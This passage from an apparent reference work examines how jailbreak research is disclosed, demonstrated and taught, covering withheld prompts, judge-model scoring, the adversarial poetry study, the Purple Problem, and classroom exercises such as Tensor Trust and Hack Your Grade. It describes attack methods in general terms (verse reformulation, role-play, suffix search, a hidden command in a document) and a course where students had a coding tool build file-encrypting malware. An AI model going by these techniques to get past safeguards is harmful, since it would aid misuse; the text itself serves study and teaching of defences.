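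Conferences also push authors towards openness. Wang and colleagues say they released their templates and code in line with CCS's open science policy, so that others could reproduce their findings. An author who withholds a prompt to reduce the risk of misuse may find it harder to meet the conference's expectations about reproducibility.

### Checking a claim without the prompt

Reproducibility matters because a reader who can't run an attack has to trust the person who did. In the MATS case, readers have to trust that the researcher used the same template on every model, copied it correctly each time, and scored the answers the models actually gave. He may have done all of this, but nobody can confirm it from his published account.

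Withholding a prompt also keeps readers from finding out what a result means. When the MATS researcher first tried his template in autumn 2025, Grok 4 was among the models it broke most reliably. In his later tests, the newer Grok 4.5 gave one harmful answer to 179 requests when it reasoned a lot, and none when it reasoned little. He suspects that SpaceXAI either improved its safeguards generally or blocked this specific jailbreak, but the company has not confirmed either. An outsider with the template could change it slightly to see whether it worked again. Without it, the best evidence is that the random attacks of Timm and colleagues still produced dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so any general improvement looks modest at best. Someone who read only the MATS figures might conclude that Grok 4.5 was very hard to jailbreak.

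Researchers who withhold prompts offer other evidence, most often scores from a judge model. The MATS researcher used a published set of requests and a published scoring guide, and he listed the settings for each model, so others can repeat everything except the attack itself. He also checked his results for mistakes and published the corrections, which makes his other figures easier to believe. About 1% of the successes were wrong or doubtful, for example because the model had refused but still included some harmful information. For every model and setting with any successes, he also checked whether at least one was clear. The single success against Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 failed this check and was probably an error, as were some or all of the five against Gemini 3.5 Flash with a lot of reasoning.

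Scores are weaker evidence when the judge also helps to find the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed report a 100% success rate on all 36 models they tested, but the same judge's verdicts also determined when the search for a prompt could stop. As they acknowledge, the search could therefore continue until the judge rated an attempt successful. When they compared three judges on a sample of cases, all three agreed on 97% of the cases from one OpenAI model but only 61% of those from one Grok model.

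More judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Owiredu-Ashley used three and took the middle score, and all three agreed that each of his four jailbreaks had succeeded. But the judges were the same three models he was attacking, so each marked some of its own answers. He also ran only one conversation for each combination of goal and model. Claude Opus 4.6 was jailbroken in two of five conversations and GPT-5.2 in one of five, a difference that could easily be chance, as he warns. He says he released the judges' scores and reasons, which lets readers check the marking but not whether the same prompts would work a second time.

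In the MATS tests, a judge can apply the scoring guide accurately and still give a high score to an answer that gets the science wrong, because the guide rewards answers for being specific and convincing. Expert review can catch such errors. A biologist at SecureBio read some of the harmful biology answers from Gemini and Grok models and found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed. The models had still given extensive, usable detail on topics with a particularly high risk of misuse. The biologist's findings are more informative than a perfect score from a judge, and the public can learn them without seeing the answers.

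The expert review is also narrow. One expert read a subset of answers from two families of models in one of the areas tested, so the verdict does not cover chemistry or cyberattacks. An expert who sees only the answers also cannot tell how the researcher obtained them. Expert review can show that an output is dangerous, but someone still has to run the prompt to show that the jailbreak works.

Controlled access comes closest to replacing publication, because an independent tester can run the attack, vary it, and try it on models that the original researcher left out. Its usefulness depends largely on who qualifies. The MATS researcher offers his full account to safety institutes and affected laboratories, which excludes most academics and all journalists. Owiredu-Ashley will consider requests from researchers generally, but he has to decide alone whom to believe. The reviewers of Wang and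 colleagues' paper could open the encrypted answers, but later readers can't tell whether any reviewer did.

Testers also have to act quickly, because developers change hosted models and eventually withdraw them. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the MATS researcher had tested it with reasoning switched on, and nobody outside the company can run that test now, with or without the template. A prompt released after a long delay may also fail because the developer has blocked it, in which case the failure would not be evidence for or against the original claim.

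Controlled access is useful to the public only if the tester publishes the results. A safety institute could publish a short statement listing the models it tested with a withheld template, the test date, and the success rate it found. Readers would then have a second source for the result without having the attack. The dispute between OpenAI and GAO could end similarly if both accepted an outside reviewer to read the full transcripts and report how much of each plan came from ChatGPT.

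## What makes a simulated demonstration safe

In a simulated demonstration, the presenter replaces the harmful goal, the target model or the output with something harmless. This is one way for a lecturer to show an attack to an audience that may be filming, whereas a tester with controlled access can run the real attack in private. For example, the lecturer might replace a question about explosives with one about baking. Such a harmless replacement for a prompt or goal is called a stand-in.

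A simulation can still reveal an attack, or be so harmless that it demonstrates nothing. The four conditions below for judging simulations are this reference's own proposal, not an established standard.

1. The demonstration produces nothing harmful.
2. The target has no connection to real users or systems.
3. Nothing the audience takes away works on deployed models.
4. The demonstration shows the same failure as the real attack.

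A safe demonstration produces no harmful output, even out of the audience's sight. If a model writes out a procedure for making a weapon while the projector is off, the procedure still exists on the presenter's laptop, and perhaps in the developer's logs. A presenter should choose a request whose full answer would do no damage even if everyone in the room copied it down.

Isolation matters most when the model can take actions. A chatbot that only writes text can do little by itself, but an assistant connected to an email account might write to real people if the attack works better than expected. A model that runs on the presenter's own computer, with invented data and no network connection, can't email anyone.

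The audience can take away slides, code, recordings and photographs of the screen. Deployed models include open-weight models that people run themselves, so an old prompt may still be unsafe to show even if a company has blocked it on its own service.

A demonstration can show the same failure as a real attack only if it starts with a working safeguard. The simplest check is for the presenter to make the request plainly, so that the audience sees the model refuse, and then repeat it with the jailbreak, which the model answers. Without the refusal, the audience can't tell whether the jailbreak bypassed a safeguard. The jailbreak should also succeed for the same reason as the real one, or the audience will learn about a weakness that real models may not have.

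### Why a harmless goal is not enough

The last two conditions are in tension. Suppose a presenter trains a local model to refuse all questions about a secret soup recipe, then extracts the recipe with a role-play prompt that also works on commercial chatbots. The recipe is harmless, but the text around the request is a real attack, and a student who photographs the slide can replace the request for the recipe with one about a pathogen.

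The presenter could weaken the prompt until it works only on the soup model. The slide would then be safe to photograph, but the soup model might be failing for an unrelated reason, such as poor training. In general, the more closely a demonstration resembles the real attack, the more of it an attacker can reuse.

Presenters can ease this conflict by hiding the prompt and showing only the refusal, the answer, and a general explanation of the mechanism. The audience then has to trust that the hidden prompt did what the presenter claims, as readers do when a paper omits its prompts. Alternatively, presenters can look for an attack that works only for its harmless goal, though few attacks written in ordinary language are that specific.

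### The adversarial poetry study

The best-known recent stand-in is a poem about baking a cake. It comes from Icaro Lab, an Italian research group run by the company DEXAI with researchers from Sapienza University of Rome. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in prose will answer it in verse.

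The team wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six about cyberattacks, three about manipulating people, and three about AI systems escaping human control. The team sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers, with the default safety settings and no follow-up messages. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe.

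The poems drew unsafe answers 62% of the time (310 of 500), but the rate varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20 poems and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to none. Fifteen of the 25 models failed on at least 70% of the poems, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 10%.

A second experiment tested whether the effect depended on the team's skill as poets. The team had a model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, with five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. Across the 25 models, the success rate rose from 8.08% for the original prose to 43.07% for the verse. The increase again differed by developer, with the rate rising from about 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from about 2% to 5% for Anthropic's.

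This second result is better evidence about verse than the 62% figure, because the benchmark requests appear in both prose and verse. The paper has no prose versions of the 20 handwritten poems behind the 62% figure, so nobody can tell how many of those requests the models would have answered anyway. The press mostly reported the 62% figure. Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*, for example, gives it as the overall success rate.

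Bisconti and colleagues left the 20 poems out of the paper "to maintain safety". They printed the cake poem instead, a few lines about a baker's oven that end by asking for the method. They call it a "sanitized structural proxy", meaning it has the same form as the withheld poems but a harmless subject.

### What the cake poem proves

The cake poem doesn't test a chatbot's safeguards, because no model would refuse to explain how to bake a cake, whether asked in prose or in verse. If a chatbot answers with a recipe, that doesn't show whether its safeguards work.

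The stand-in does help readers picture the kind of text that fooled the models, as long as they understand that the 62% comes from other poems. "Poetry" could mean a nursery rhyme or a page of free verse, and the stand-in shows roughly what the team wrote.

Even as an illustration, a simulated demonstration may leave out the part that matters most. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same lab, examined why verse works as a jailbreak. The researchers tested one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose requests and 46.92% of the verse ones. They then added or removed one poetic device at a time in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Removing the rhyme made the model refuse five of 30 poems it had previously answered. Adding rhyme to prose that the model had refused made it answer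 seven of 30, but the rhymes in those seven had also displaced words that models tend to refuse. When the researchers put explicitly harmful words back into the poems, the model's behaviour changed again.

The researchers concluded that no single poetic device explains why verse gets past a model's refusals. Verse differs from ordinary prose in many ways at once, and it also tends to leave out the plain words that training has taught the model to refuse. A harmless stand-in, such as a request for a cake recipe, has no such words to leave out, so it shows the style of the attack but not how verse hides a harmful request.

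The cake poem also shows attackers the form of the withheld poems, which they could reuse with a different subject. Writing a new poem takes more effort than filling a gap in a template, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,200 poems from a single set of instructions. Most of what an attacker gains, though, comes from the paper's main finding that verse works, which the team could hardly have left out. As with the many-shot attack, knowing how the attack works is close to knowing how to carry it out.

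### Criticism of the study, and the lab's answers

In Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, the security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision to withhold the poems and called on the team to release their data. His objection has some force, because outsiders can't check how harmful the requests were, whether the poems meant the same thing as a plain request, or how the team chose them. The team calls them the "Top 20" prompts in one of the paper's table captions, so it may have written more and kept the ones that worked best. If so, the 62% figure would overstate how well a typical poem works.

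The missing poems matter less for the central claim, because other researchers can convert benchmark requests into verse themselves and compare the success rates. They would need the original handwritten poems only to check the 62% figure.

Withholding the poems also made the story more exciting. The Decoder's *Roses are red, violets are blue* stated plainly that the team had kept the prompts private and offered an adjusted example, while the headline of Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* focused on the secrecy. A reader could easily conclude that the 20 poems were uniquely powerful, although the second experiment had shown that ordinary machine-generated verse had much of the same effect.

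The writer David Gerard considered the paper marketing for DEXAI, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's post. Most of the authors have ties to the company, which sells services related to ethical AI. Those ties are a reason to check the work carefully, but they don't make the measurements wrong. Another reader reported that Gerard had also asked why the team used chatbots to write the verse. That reader suggested that automatic conversion shows how little effort the attack takes.

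The paper's judging method has two weaknesses. All three judge models were among the 25 models tested, so each helped grade its own answers. The judging rules also counted an answer as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it contained no useful detail. Five people labelled 600 answers to check the judges, and the team reports that their labels agreed strongly with the judges'. That makes large errors unlikely, but people who follow the same rules will also count a willing but useless answer as unsafe.

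The word "universal" in the title is too strong, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.27% of the benchmark requests in prose and 0.60% in verse. The verse was also much longer than the prose, so some of the effect may come from length. In Sorokoletova and colleagues' own data, verse was 3.3 times as long as prose on average.

Bisconti and colleagues acknowledged that they had not identified the mechanism, and DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported that it was "not entirely clear why" the attack worked. Sorokoletova and colleagues offer a partial answer. They studied one fairly small model and found that its attention patterns, the weights it gives to different parts of the text, clearly distinguished verse from prose but were much worse at predicting which poems would succeed. So the model seems to detect that the text is a poem and still fails to apply its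 safety training. This explanation may not hold for larger models.

The lab still withholds the poems. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that uses stories, which succeeded 71.3% of the time on 26 models. The lab again withheld the prompts and outputs, but it offers access on request. This partly answers Schneier's objection, since researchers who are granted access can check the claims. But the paper also prints the structure of the attack with the harmful part left blank, which gives an attacker considerably more than the cake poem did. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, also from the lab, includes a sample of its machine-converted verse.

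### The Purple Problem

The cake poem would show that the jailbreak worked if the model had a rule against writing about cake. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used a similarly harmless rule in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They defined an output as unsafe only if it contained the word "purple", trained models never to produce the word, and then attacked those models.

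They chose this odd rule to separate two ways a safeguard can fail. The definition of what the model must not do can be wrong, or the enforcement of that definition can fail. When a real safeguard fails, it is often hard to tell which happened, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. It is clear whether an answer contains "purple", so any failure must be a failure of enforcement.

The researchers used three small open-weight models and had ChatGPT generate 3,552 questions likely to draw out the word. Before any training, the models avoided it on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. After one common form of training on good and bad answers, all three avoided it on every test question. The researchers tested the safeguard in the usual way, on new questions of the same kind.

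The researchers then attacked the trained models with the suffix search that Zou, Wang and colleagues had published in 2023. With the strings it found, none of the models avoided the word "purple" in more than 3.5% of tests. The researchers trained the models again with some of these strings included, and the models completely resisted new strings of the same type. But when the researchers reran the search on the retrained models, the models avoided the word in only 0% to 8.7% of answers.

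The extra training did increase the computation the attack needed. For one model, the search originally needed a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 100 steps. After one round of training it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps, and after a second, 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. A defence that rewrites each question before the model reads it stopped the original attack almost completely, but it was less effective against an attack the researchers designed to account for the rewriting.

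The only type of defence that worked was a program that checks each answer and blocks any that contain "purple". It can't fail, because the check is the same as the definition of an unsafe answer. Real developers can check answers with a classifier, but it can only approximate what counts as dangerous, and an attacker can look for harmful answers it misses.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the definition matters. When asked what colour red and blue make, a trained model replied "a color that is intermediate between the two". This fully satisfies the purple rule because it avoids the word "purple", but an answer that avoided naming a nerve agent and still explained how to make it would be dangerous.

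The Purple Problem can therefore show that training may look flawless in ordinary tests and still fail against an attacker who adapts, even when the rule is very simple. It illustrates well why researchers distrust a defence tested only against old attacks. It can't show how often today's commercial safeguards fail, because the models date from 2023 and had about seven billion parameters, the attacker could see those parameters, and the researchers trained the models on a rule about one word, which is much narrower than a general reluctance to help with weapons. Attackers on a hosted model can't see its parameters and also have to get past its classifiers.

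The experiment also suits a presentation because the string it produces is of little use to someone who photographs it. The search looks for a string that makes the model begin its answer with "Purple", and that string has no wording that could be reused with a different request, as a role-play prompt does. The program that found the string is riskier to share because it can search for other answers too. A presenter can show the string and the results and leave out the code, although in this case the code is already public.

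### The EICAR test file and why jailbreaks have no equivalent

Antivirus software has a better-established harmless test, the EICAR test file. The European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR) developed it with the Computer Antivirus Research Organization, and makers of antivirus programs agreed to treat it as if it were a virus. Anyone can put the file on a computer to test a scanner without handling real malware. Some scanners ignore the file, however, and those that detect it may describe it differently from a real virus. Spam filters have a similar test, a fixed string that SpamAssassin scores at 1,000 points by default, enough for any installation to flag the message as spam.

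The EICAR file tests whether a virus scanner is running. It doesn't test whether the scanner can recognise an unfamiliar virus, because a program that detected only the EICAR file would pass.

AI developers could agree on a harmless phrase that every model refuses to answer, much like the EICAR file, a harmless test file that antivirus scanners are designed to catch. A company could use the phrase to check that its product's safeguards are switched on. It would be much less useful for demonstrating a jailbreak, which has to show a safeguard missing something it should have caught.

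To use the agreed phrase in a demonstration, a presenter would have to disguise it and get the model to answer. If the model refused only the exact phrase, a single spelling mistake might get past the refusal, and the demonstration would show nothing about how the model handles requests about weapons. If the developer had instead trained the model to refuse the phrase in the same way as dangerous requests, the demonstration would show the real failure. But the same technique would probably work on dangerous requests too, so the audience would have learned a working jailbreak. The EICAR file doesn't have this problem, because nobody can learn to write a virus from it.

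### Four designs compared

The table scores four common designs against the conditions. It assumes that the audience can see the prompt.

| Design | Produces nothing harmful | Target isolated | Nothing usable to take away | Same failure as the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted mock-up, in which the presenter writes both sides of the conversation | Yes | Yes, since no model is involved | Yes, if the script contains no real attack wording | No |
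| The cake poem | Yes | Not needed, since the request is harmless on any model | Partly, since it shows the form of the real poems | No, since no safeguard forbids cake |
| Real technique with a harmless goal on a local model | Yes | Yes | Often no, since a user can swap the goal | Yes, if the model first refuses the plain request |
| Live attack on a commercial model with the output blurred | No | No | No | Yes |

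None of the four meets every condition. The scripted mock-up and the cake poem are safe mainly because they don't attack anything. They can explain an idea to people who have never heard of jailbreaks, but they shouldn't convince a sceptic that the attack works.

The local model comes closest to meeting all four, and a presenter can improve it. Hiding the prompt removes most of what an attacker could reuse, as does choosing an attack that is tied to its goal, like the strings in the Purple Problem. The presenter could also use an old technique that no longer works on deployed models, but confirming this would mean trying it on them, perhaps with the developers' permission, and the result could change with the next release. The model also has to be set up to refuse a harmless topic. An instruction not to discuss soup is easy to write, but it tests whether the model follows instructions. Training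 the model to refuse, as Kim and colleagues did with "purple", is closer to the safeguard that a real jailbreak attacks. Even then, success against a small local model is weak evidence of how well a commercial system with several layers of protection would hold up.

A live attack is the most dramatic kind of demonstration and the least safe. Blurring the answer hides it from the audience, but the model has still produced it, and a copy remains on the presenter's machine and probably on the company's servers. If the attack succeeds, it also shows the audience that the visible prompt works, and anyone who copies the prompt can get another answer.

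Blurring also removes much of the evidence that would justify this risk. The audience can see that the model did not refuse, but must take the presenter's word that the answer was dangerous. The same is true of a recording or an expert's written verdict, and neither requires a live attack. A presenter who needs to prove that a commercial model is vulnerable does better to let an independent tester confirm it beforehand and report the result. For students who want to try attacks themselves, an exercise on a deliberately vulnerable practice system is better than a stage show.

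### Labelling a scripted mock-up

A scripted mock-up has to carry a label because a conversation the presenter invented looks the same on a slide as one a model really had. The presenter decided in advance that the attack would succeed, so its success is not evidence about any model. Viewers who don't know this may believe they have seen a real product fail, and if the slide carries a company's name or copies the look of its chatbot, they will blame that company for words its model never wrote.

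Scripts also tend to make jailbreaks look easier than they are. The scripted model complies on the first attempt, because writing out 30 failures would be tedious. A presenter can correct this by including a refusal or two in the script, or by showing a measured success rate from a published study next to it.

Jailbreak researchers already ask people to believe results whose prompts and outputs they can't see. If a lecturer is caught passing off an unlabelled script as a real test, people have a reason to doubt honest researchers too.

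Every slide or frame that shows the conversation should carry a label in plain words, such as "Scripted example. No AI model wrote this text." A spoken warning is not enough, because screenshots and short clips circulate without it. The chatbot in the script should have an invented name and a plain design.

A presenter who writes a realistic jailbreak prompt for a simulated demonstration may find that it works on a real model. It is safer to replace the prompt with a short description of what the user does, such as "the user presents the request as fiction", and to leave the harmful answer blank. Presenters don't need to look up real instructions to make an invented answer convincing.

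An edited recording of a real test contains evidence, so it needs a different label from a simulation. The presenter should state the model, version, and date, mark each cut, and say how many attempts came before the one on screen.

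## Exercises in which students attack a model

Some teachers let students attack a model themselves instead of watching a demonstration. Students have to guess what will work and, when an attack fails, try to understand why. The exercises differ in what students attack, what counts as winning and what they can still use afterwards. The table compares five of them with a course that has no practical attacks.

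| Course or game | What students attack | What counts as winning | What students take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Your Grade, an assignment at Duke University | A chatbot with instructions not to award an A | A high grade from the chatbot | Prompts that worked on one small commercial model |
| Tensor Trust, an online game | Other players' accounts, each guarded by a model | Making the model reply "access granted" | The full text of every attack on their own account |
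| A two-week graduate module in cybersecurity | Open models on a local practice platform | Getting past the model's training or extracting private data | Practice with attacks that may work on other copies of the models |
| A security course at Portland State University | Deliberately vulnerable applications | Making an application leak, delete or run something it shouldn't | Attack methods, and safer versions of some applications |
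| A tutorial at the University of Edinburgh | Commercial chatbots | An answer that the company meant to block | Prompts that work on products in use, and simple filters |
| A seven-week course at Shibaura Institute of Technology | Nothing | A good plan for testing an AI system and reducing its risks | The plan |

### Games with harmless goals

In Hack Your Grade, a student asks a chatbot for an A, and it might offer 75, then 78 if the student keeps pushing. The final offer is the student's real grade for the assignment. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI published an edited interview with the teacher, Brinnae Bent. The company's education site, OpenAI Academy (2025), also posted a video about the assignment. Bent said some students persisted or described how hard they had worked, while others used prompt injection, such as giving the chatbot a different role.

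A real grade makes students care, but it rewards success rather than understanding. A student who copies a friend's prompt can get an A, while one who works out why the chatbot resists may get a 78. Luck also affects the result. A teacher could keep the game but grade a short written account of which attempts failed and why. Students can also use the same skill on chatbots that mark ordinary coursework. In one large university course that used a language model as a teaching assistant, 47% of students tried to manipulate it into giving them a higher score.

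Online games have similar goals. In Gandalf, made by the security company Lakera, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, players tried to make a model print a fixed phrase. In Tensor Trust, each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a model and tries to break into other players' accounts. Software can check for an exact word or phrase, so these games need no judge model. *Tensor Trust* (2023), the paper about the game, gives this as one reason for the choice of goal.

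Anand's *Students hacking LLM prompts* describes a simpler version for about 700 students. Each student wrote one prompt to protect a secret word and another to extract the word from classmates' models. The defence won 97% of the time, but one attack succeeded in 61% of its attempts.

Tensor Trust reports that strategies from its game made it easier to construct attacks on real applications. Such a game can therefore violate the condition that the audience takes away nothing that works on deployed models.

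Tensor Trust players also learn from the attacks on their own accounts, because the game shows them the full text. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from the game. It compared the attacks each player received with matched attacks that similar players received at the same time but that player did not. Within a week, players had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defences, but only 0.03% of the matched attacks. They rarely reused failed attacks, even those that failed because the model added extra words after "access granted".

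The same record helped players defend themselves. Owners of broken accounts who returned within a week changed their defence 78% of the time. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

These results suggest that someone who sees an attack work is likely to remember it, though they don't show that students would attack real products. The game rewarded attacking, and most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others. Chen and colleagues propose testing whether defenders could manage with a description of the technique instead of the full text of the attack. A teacher could try this by telling students what kind of attack got past their defence and letting them work out the wording.

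### Practice systems and commercial products

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a Portland State course that uses applications with known flaws. One is a database assistant that will delete records if a user asks it to. Students attack it, then work with a safer version that permits only one kind of lookup and rejects usernames containing anything but letters and digits. In a later exercise, a document about a Pokémon character contains a hidden command, which the assistant runs when a student asks about the character and it reads the document. The command only fetches the university's home page, so students see the same failure as in a real prompt injection, but with a trivial result.

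Other exercises in the course are riskier. Students ask models to write phishing messages and fake news, then test whether models can detect them. They also use four or five prompts to get an AI coding tool to build a program that hides its own code, encrypts files and uploads them to a server. A criminal could use such a program no matter where a student had written it. Feng and Baker-Robinson have released all the course materials publicly. Their paper does not report any measure of what students learned.

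*Words As Weapons*, a tutorial on prompt injection, pairs every simulated attack with a defence. This is a sensible rule for any course, because students find out whether they understand a weakness when they try to fix it.

The two-week graduate module runs open models on its own platform, so students can attack them without sending anything to a company. Students in the University of Edinburgh's tutorial instead test products that the public uses. According to the slides for *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they first list topics that they think companies do or should restrict. They then choose three chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and try to get past the safeguards. Afterward, they write five simple filters for the prompts that got through.

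Attacking a deployed model teaches students things a practice system can't, such as how much companies differ in what their models refuse. But if an attack succeeds, the student has a working jailbreak for that model and perhaps a dangerous answer. Writing filters is also a good exercise, since a student who blocks a word will soon find that the filter stops some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones.

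The slides contain no guidance on the companies' terms of use. Providers' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards without permission, which a teacher cannot grant on a provider's behalf. An automated monitor is unlikely to distinguish a tutorial from a real attack, so a student could lose an account they need for other work. If the class shares a university account, everyone could lose access. Any legal protection that a developer offers security researchers may not cover a class exercise. Teachers can avoid most of these problems by using local models. A teacher who wants students to test a commercial product should read its current terms, get the provider's written permission, and set up separate accounts for the exercise.

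### Disturbing answers

Students who attack a chatbot may also read things that upset them, even when they ask for nothing extreme. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop for professionals, including some who work in online safety. The models consistently refused plainly harmful requests, such as instructions for violence, but gave unsafe answers in some milder conversations. A participant playing someone with depression asked for the tallest buildings in New York City, and the chatbot listed them. Participants who asked about loneliness and connecting with children got advice that could have helped someone groom a child.

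A warning about extreme requests wouldn't have prepared anyone for those answers. Teachers should tell students beforehand what kinds of material may come up, let them stop or choose another assignment without losing marks, and tell them who they can talk to afterwards. Teachers can avoid most of the problem by choosing a harmless goal for the attack, which spares a student with experience of self-harm from having to explain why they don't want to take part.

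### How much students learn

Most of the evidence about these exercises comes from the people who taught them. Bent told OpenAI that students found her assignment fun and that it helped them think like a hacker, but she gave no measurements. The two-week module had 16 students, who averaged 88% on a quiz afterwards, but that average alone doesn't show how much they already knew. The module's report also states that 90% of students felt more confident, though students can become more confident without becoming more skilled. The 90% figure can't describe all 16 students, since 14 would be 88% and 15 would be 94%, so some probably didn't answer.

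Shibaura's course in Japan, by contrast, had no coding labs. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the course's 35 students attended lectures and guest talks, discussed AI failures in groups, and planned how to test a system and reduce its risks. Nineteen students answered a voluntary survey at the end. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat learned to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they hadn't at all. The 16 were 84% of respondents, but they would be only 46% of the whole class if no student who skipped the survey agreed with them.

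Some students wanted more technical work, but many of these requests were for short demonstrations rather than full labs. Tan and colleagues plan to add teacher-run demonstrations of five to eight minutes, perhaps including a prompt injection. They acknowledge that they gave no quizzes before and after the course and that nobody marked the final reports blind. The survey therefore supports only the first half of their conclusion that the design was "feasible and effective".

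Students gave favourable reports with and without practical attacks, so these surveys can't settle which approach teaches more. A proper test would assign students at random either to attack a practice system or to spend the same time on an explanation and a short demonstration of the same attacks. Both groups would take a test beforehand. Afterwards, markers who didn't know which group a student was in would check whether the student could:

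- explain why an unfamiliar attack works
- predict whether a proposed fix would stop it
- build a safeguard that blocks new attacks without refusing harmless requests.

Researchers should repeat the test some months later, because practice may mainly improve how much students remember. They should also give each group a harmless goal and measure how well it can attack an unfamiliar model. If practice makes students much better attackers but only slightly better defenders, explaining attacks may be the better choice.

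Most of these classes are too small for such a test. With 16 students split into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) They would need about 64 students in each group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which would still matter to a teacher. Anand's 700 students would be more than enough, although friends in different groups might share their attacks, making a difference between the groups harder to detect.

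### Calgary's virus-writing course

Computer security teachers had a similar argument over viruses in 2003, when the University of Calgary announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware, in which students would write viruses and other malicious programs. The course was open only to fourth-year students, and the university expected 16, according to IT World Canada.

Antivirus professionals objected strongly. eWeek's *Virus writing course stirs controversy* reported a joint statement in which two of their associations argued that students could dissect existing viruses instead of creating new ones, or write safe programs that show how a virus gets into a computer but leave out the part that copies itself. The second suggestion was in effect a simulated demonstration. A consultant at the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that none of his staff who had stopped malicious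 code had ever needed to write a virus.

Robert Vibert, a spokesman for the two associations, told ITBusiness.ca that no laboratory could stop students from writing a slightly different virus at home. The security author Rob Slade thought that learning to write viruses would be useless for defence, because students would concentrate on the few techniques they had practised and overlook thousands of others. The antivirus companies Sophos and Trend Micro said they wouldn't hire anyone who had taken the course, according to *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* (Gaudin, 2003).

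John Aycock, who taught the course, believed that professionals had to be able to write a virus to stop one. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) reported this view and dismissed it. A university spokesman told Gaudin that nobody would spend $40,000 and wait years for a place just to become a criminal, since there were easier ways. This is a good answer to the fear that criminals would enrol, but it doesn't address the objection that students could learn as much by taking existing viruses apart. Neither side offered measurements.

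In *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, Aycock and Barker (2004) explain that they based the laboratory's rules on those for handling biological hazards. Students had to spend about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics, and sign a legal agreement, before they could enter. They worked in pairs, and a computer would start a session only if both partners logged in, so breaking the rules required an accomplice. The room had cameras and no connection to outside networks. Phones and disks were not allowed past a line of tape on the floor, and Aycock made a point of leaving his own phone behind it. Every virus had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from working outside the laboratory or after December 2003.

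Aycock and Barker reported a few minor maintenance problems, none related to security. But they hadn't measured how well the legal, ethical and social safeguards worked, and they admitted that no technical measure could stop someone from working outside the laboratory. Their record shows that the laboratory was secure for one term, but not what students did with the skill later.

Calgary added a course on spam and spyware in 2005, and the industry was friendlier. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* reports that the head of one security company said he would rather hire someone who had already learned how spam works. Spyware doesn't copy itself as a virus does, which may partly explain the change. The assignments also gave defence equal weight. Aycock's *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry* describes how students wrote spyware, exchanged it with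 classmates, and then wrote programs to detect and remove it. Because some real spam was sexually explicit, Aycock warned students early on and discussed professional behaviour.

George Ledin, who taught at Sonoma State University in California, had argued that computer science students should write their own viruses. But according to Schneier's *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, nobody in Ledin's course wrote one for a class project, and no new malware escaped. So a malware course could at least run without virus writing, as the antivirus associations had said. Virus Bulletin's *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008), written by people who taught the subject, noted a public perception that antivirus companies did too little research and didn't support alternatives.

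Calgary's physical precautions would do little for a course on jailbreaks. A jailbreak can't spread by itself, but a student can memorize one and use it elsewhere. Vibert's objection is therefore stronger for jailbreaks than it was for viruses, because the student doesn't have to write a new one at home. The rules on law, ethics and shared responsibility are easier to transfer. The idea of a built-in limit is too, since a teacher can choose attacks that depend on a flaw in the practice model and fail on other models.

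### Open courses and enrolled students

Calgary could also choose its students. Undergraduates applying for the 2005 course needed good grades and had to write a one-page essay on why they wanted to take it. A committee assessed the essays, and graduate students had an interview. Aycock checked the identity of everyone at the lectures and admitted only enrolled students.

Teachers of open online courses can't do this. XLab, a group at the University of Chicago, has published a free guide in which readers reproduce well-known jailbreaks in code, including the suffix attack and many-shot jailbreaking. The guide also covers defences and includes a note on ethics. *AI Jailbreaking for Beginners*, a paid course by McCarthy on a commercial site, is open to anyone, including people who have never used a language model. McCarthy used to run an online forum for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks. His students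 practise on an open model he set up for the course, which keeps the exercises away from commercial products but doesn't prevent anyone from using the techniques on those products later.

Aycock argued that a spammer could find bulk-mailing software in four minutes with a search engine, while organised knowledge, including defences, was much harder to find. Teachers of open courses can argue the same about jailbreaks. Open courses also help people without access to a good university. XLab says many applicants to its research fellowship had missed out on a place because they couldn't show the necessary skills.

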